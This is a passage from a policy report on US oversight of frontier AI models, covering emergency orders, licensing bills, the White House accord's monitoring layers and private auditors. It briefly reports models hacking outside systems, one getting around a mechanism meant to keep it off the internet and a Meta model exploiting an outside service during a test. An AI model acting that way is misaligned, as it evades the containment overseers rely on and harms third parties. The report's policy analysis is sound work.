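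2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The department has to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove its case.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which can be renewed on a new finding.
4. A developer can challenge a final order in court.

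Under these rules, Anthropic would have received reasons for the order on 12 June and a description of what it had to do to get Fable 5 back. Lutnick would have struggled to justify the order if, as Anthropic says, small public models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. But a provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The withdrawal lasted 18 days, so Anthropic might have had its model back before the hearing ended.

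The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export law for that purpose. But the bill might not stop an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign military intelligence, which is the subject of the rule Lutnick cited in his letter. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

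In December Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed requiring a licence, the strictest option. His MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes the bill as "in effect formalizing" what the Trump administration already does.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release | If the tester runs out of time |
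|---|---|---|---|
| Current British practice | AISI, with the developer's consent | The developer | The developer can release |
| Warner's July bill | NSA | The developer | The developer can release after 21 days |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer, which must publish its response to the findings | The developer can release without penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private assessors | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | Release does not depend on an assessment |
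| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator | The model waits for approval |
| White House accord | Auditors or evaluators from outside the company | The developer | Release does not depend on an audit |

### The accord of 29 September

The administration chose the last of these options. On the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

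- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

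None of the layers involves a government tester. The accord gives no agency access to a model, and the auditors report to the company's own board, so government testing still depends on the June order and the companies' agreements with the Commerce Department. Meta signed the accord but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May, while Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

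The accord's controls apply during training, unlike a test just before release. Their success will depend on whether executives listen to their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to independent directors could make such warnings harder to ignore.

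Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading companies already had many of these measures in place, and that the safeguards sometimes failed. For example, the model that attacked Hugging Face had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

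On 3 December Reuters reported deadlines for putting the accord into practice. The six companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check are final.

### Does voluntary access work better?

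The best argument for voluntary access is that cooperative companies give testers more than a law could easily require. Anthropic shared classifier scores, for example, and OpenAI met with AISI weekly in 2025. Cooperation can also be fast, as when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. A company that feared a fine or a ban might have its lawyers review every conversation with testers.

But voluntary access failed in early 2024, when most of the big developers withheld their models, and again with Mythos 5.1. Developers could still cooperate beyond a legal minimum. Warner's July bill, for example, would require a developer to hand over a model's weights, but the developer could still offer the NSA its classifier scores and a weekly call. The worry about lawyers is much more serious with a licence requirement, because the testers' findings could then keep a product off the market.

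Supporters of a law also say that it would treat companies equally and make clear what the government requires of them. The events of June are good evidence for this. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its public launch but forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after release, and no published rule explained the difference. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups told Senate leaders that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards. They wanted independent evaluations both before companies used models internally and before they released them to the public.

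A law would take time to provide that certainty. Khan cites a 2022 act that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and Warner's bill leaves the decisive thresholds to a board that does not exist yet. Khan is especially worried that Congress might override state laws, such as California's SB 53, before the federal system works. Developers could then temporarily face fewer enforceable rules than they do now.

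### Private auditors and political gates

Private auditors could take on some of the work of the government's small testing centre. Outside reviewers have already been useful, as when SecureBio gave an early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra and METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

But both organisations needed the developer's permission, and there are few others like them. Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist and points out that the companies would choose and pay them. She argues that government testers could be quicker to set up and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. eWeek also reports that a mistake during a private test by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service.

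The July version of the FRONTIER Act deals with some of these problems. It requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, gives them access to the developer's records and staff, and lets Commerce revoke their licences. But it also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade more firms to become assessors, but a careless assessor would risk little beyond losing its licence.

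Other critics oppose any gate on release because large companies can afford to comply and officials can use it against companies they dislike. The advantage to large companies depends partly on which developers are covered. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would exempt start-ups. OpenAI's blueprint sets no such thresholds, and Khan warns that its tests and audits could work like a tollbooth for a young company about to reach the frontier.

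The danger of political use already exists without a licensing law. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and in September it asked two companies to keep new models from a British tester. Written reasons, a burden of proof and court review would make it harder for officials to abuse the power to block a model. A licence carries more risk of abuse than an emergency order because an official can stop a release by delaying approval, whereas an emergency order requires the official to act and give reasons. The MONITOR Act would also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5 in June.

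### After the November elections

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Cruz said his committee could not take up the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar until after the election.

The proposals have become stricter since Democrats won both houses in November. They take control in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, namely Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from the Democrat Lori Trahan, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden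 them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation in mid-September. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) nevertheless says that the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. The accord's minimum standards are due four weeks after the new Congress begins. If the administration publishes them, legislators will have a text that six companies have already agreed to follow.
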